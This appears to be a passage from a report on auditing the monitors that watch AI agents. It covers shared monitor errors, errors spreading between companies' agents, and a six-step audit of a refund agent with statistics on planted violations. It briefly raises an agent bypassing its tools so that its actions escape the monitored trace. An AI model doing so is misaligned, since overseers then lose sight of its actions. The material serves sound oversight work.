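Errors that monitors share can be worse for customers than independent ones. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest customers because of something permanent, such as an address without a house number. If five shops use independent monitors, the chance that all five flag the same honest customer is about one in three million. If they share a monitor, the chance is one in 20, and the customer can't escape the error by shopping elsewhere. In practice, separate monitors often learn from similar data, so their errors overlap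 and the true figure would lie between the two.

Companies that pass verdicts to each other can produce the same effect without a shared monitor. The ICO warns that inaccurate information or bias could spread through an agent's chain of processing and affect later decisions, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). For example, if one shop's log wrongly marks a customer as suspicious and another shop's agent reads the log, the second shop may treat her as suspicious too.

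An industry could standardise log formats and the way companies measure errors without requiring everyone to use the same detector, much as AgenticRV translates the verdicts of very different monitors into a common vocabulary. Test cases also need some variety, because if everyone tunes their monitors on one public collection, different products may end up with the same blind spots. A regulator or industry body could keep part of its test set secret and replace it regularly.

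### Who checks the monitor

One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. There is no complete answer, because each party that could check the monitor has a weakness. An organization's own staff know the work but may not want to report bad results. The monitor's supplier has the technical knowledge but also has an interest in selling the product. An outside auditor has less at stake but depends on the organization for access and usually for payment.

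Participants also disagreed about how monitoring differs from an audit, or at least asked. A workable distinction is that a monitor judges the agent's actions as they happen, while an audit examines at intervals whether the monitor's judgements and records deserve trust. For the refund agent, an audit could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the trace with records from another source. If the bank shows 5,012 refunds and the trace 5,000, then 12 payments bypassed the log or got lost.
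2. Plant violations and count how many the monitor catches.
3. Examine a random sample of actions that the monitor allowed.
4. Test for differences between groups of customers, with paired cases and random audits.
5. Follow a sample of alarms to find out who received them, how quickly they responded and whether they were right.
6. Review every change to the rules and thresholds since the last audit.

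The first step deserves priority because error rates calculated from an incomplete trace can be badly wrong. It also tests whether the agent has found a way to bypass its tools, which the monitor can't detect from the trace alone.

An auditor can plant violations and count how many the monitor catches, which gives a figure that outsiders can understand. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59, its true positive rate is at least 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, because a monitor with a lower rate would catch all 59 less than one time in 20. To show a rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, the monitor must catch 299 out of 299. These figures apply only to violations like the planted ones, so the auditor should write her own instead of using examples from the supplier, who may have tuned the monitor on them.

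The three American agencies include testing monitors and partnering with independent outside auditors among their practices. To keep an outside auditor independent, the audited business shouldn't be able to choose which weeks she examines, stop her from publishing serious findings, or dismiss her for reaching them. The scope of the audit also matters. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was independent, but it couldn't cover OpenAI's safeguards.

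Someone must then check the auditors, and accreditation bodies can do part of this. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation shows that an auditor follows a proper method, but it doesn't prove that a particular audit was right.

Adding layers of inspectors helps only if each has information the others lack. The bank's payment records don't depend on the shop's trace, and customers know whether their money arrived. Letting the public report wrongful refusals would therefore reveal some errors that every inspector missed.
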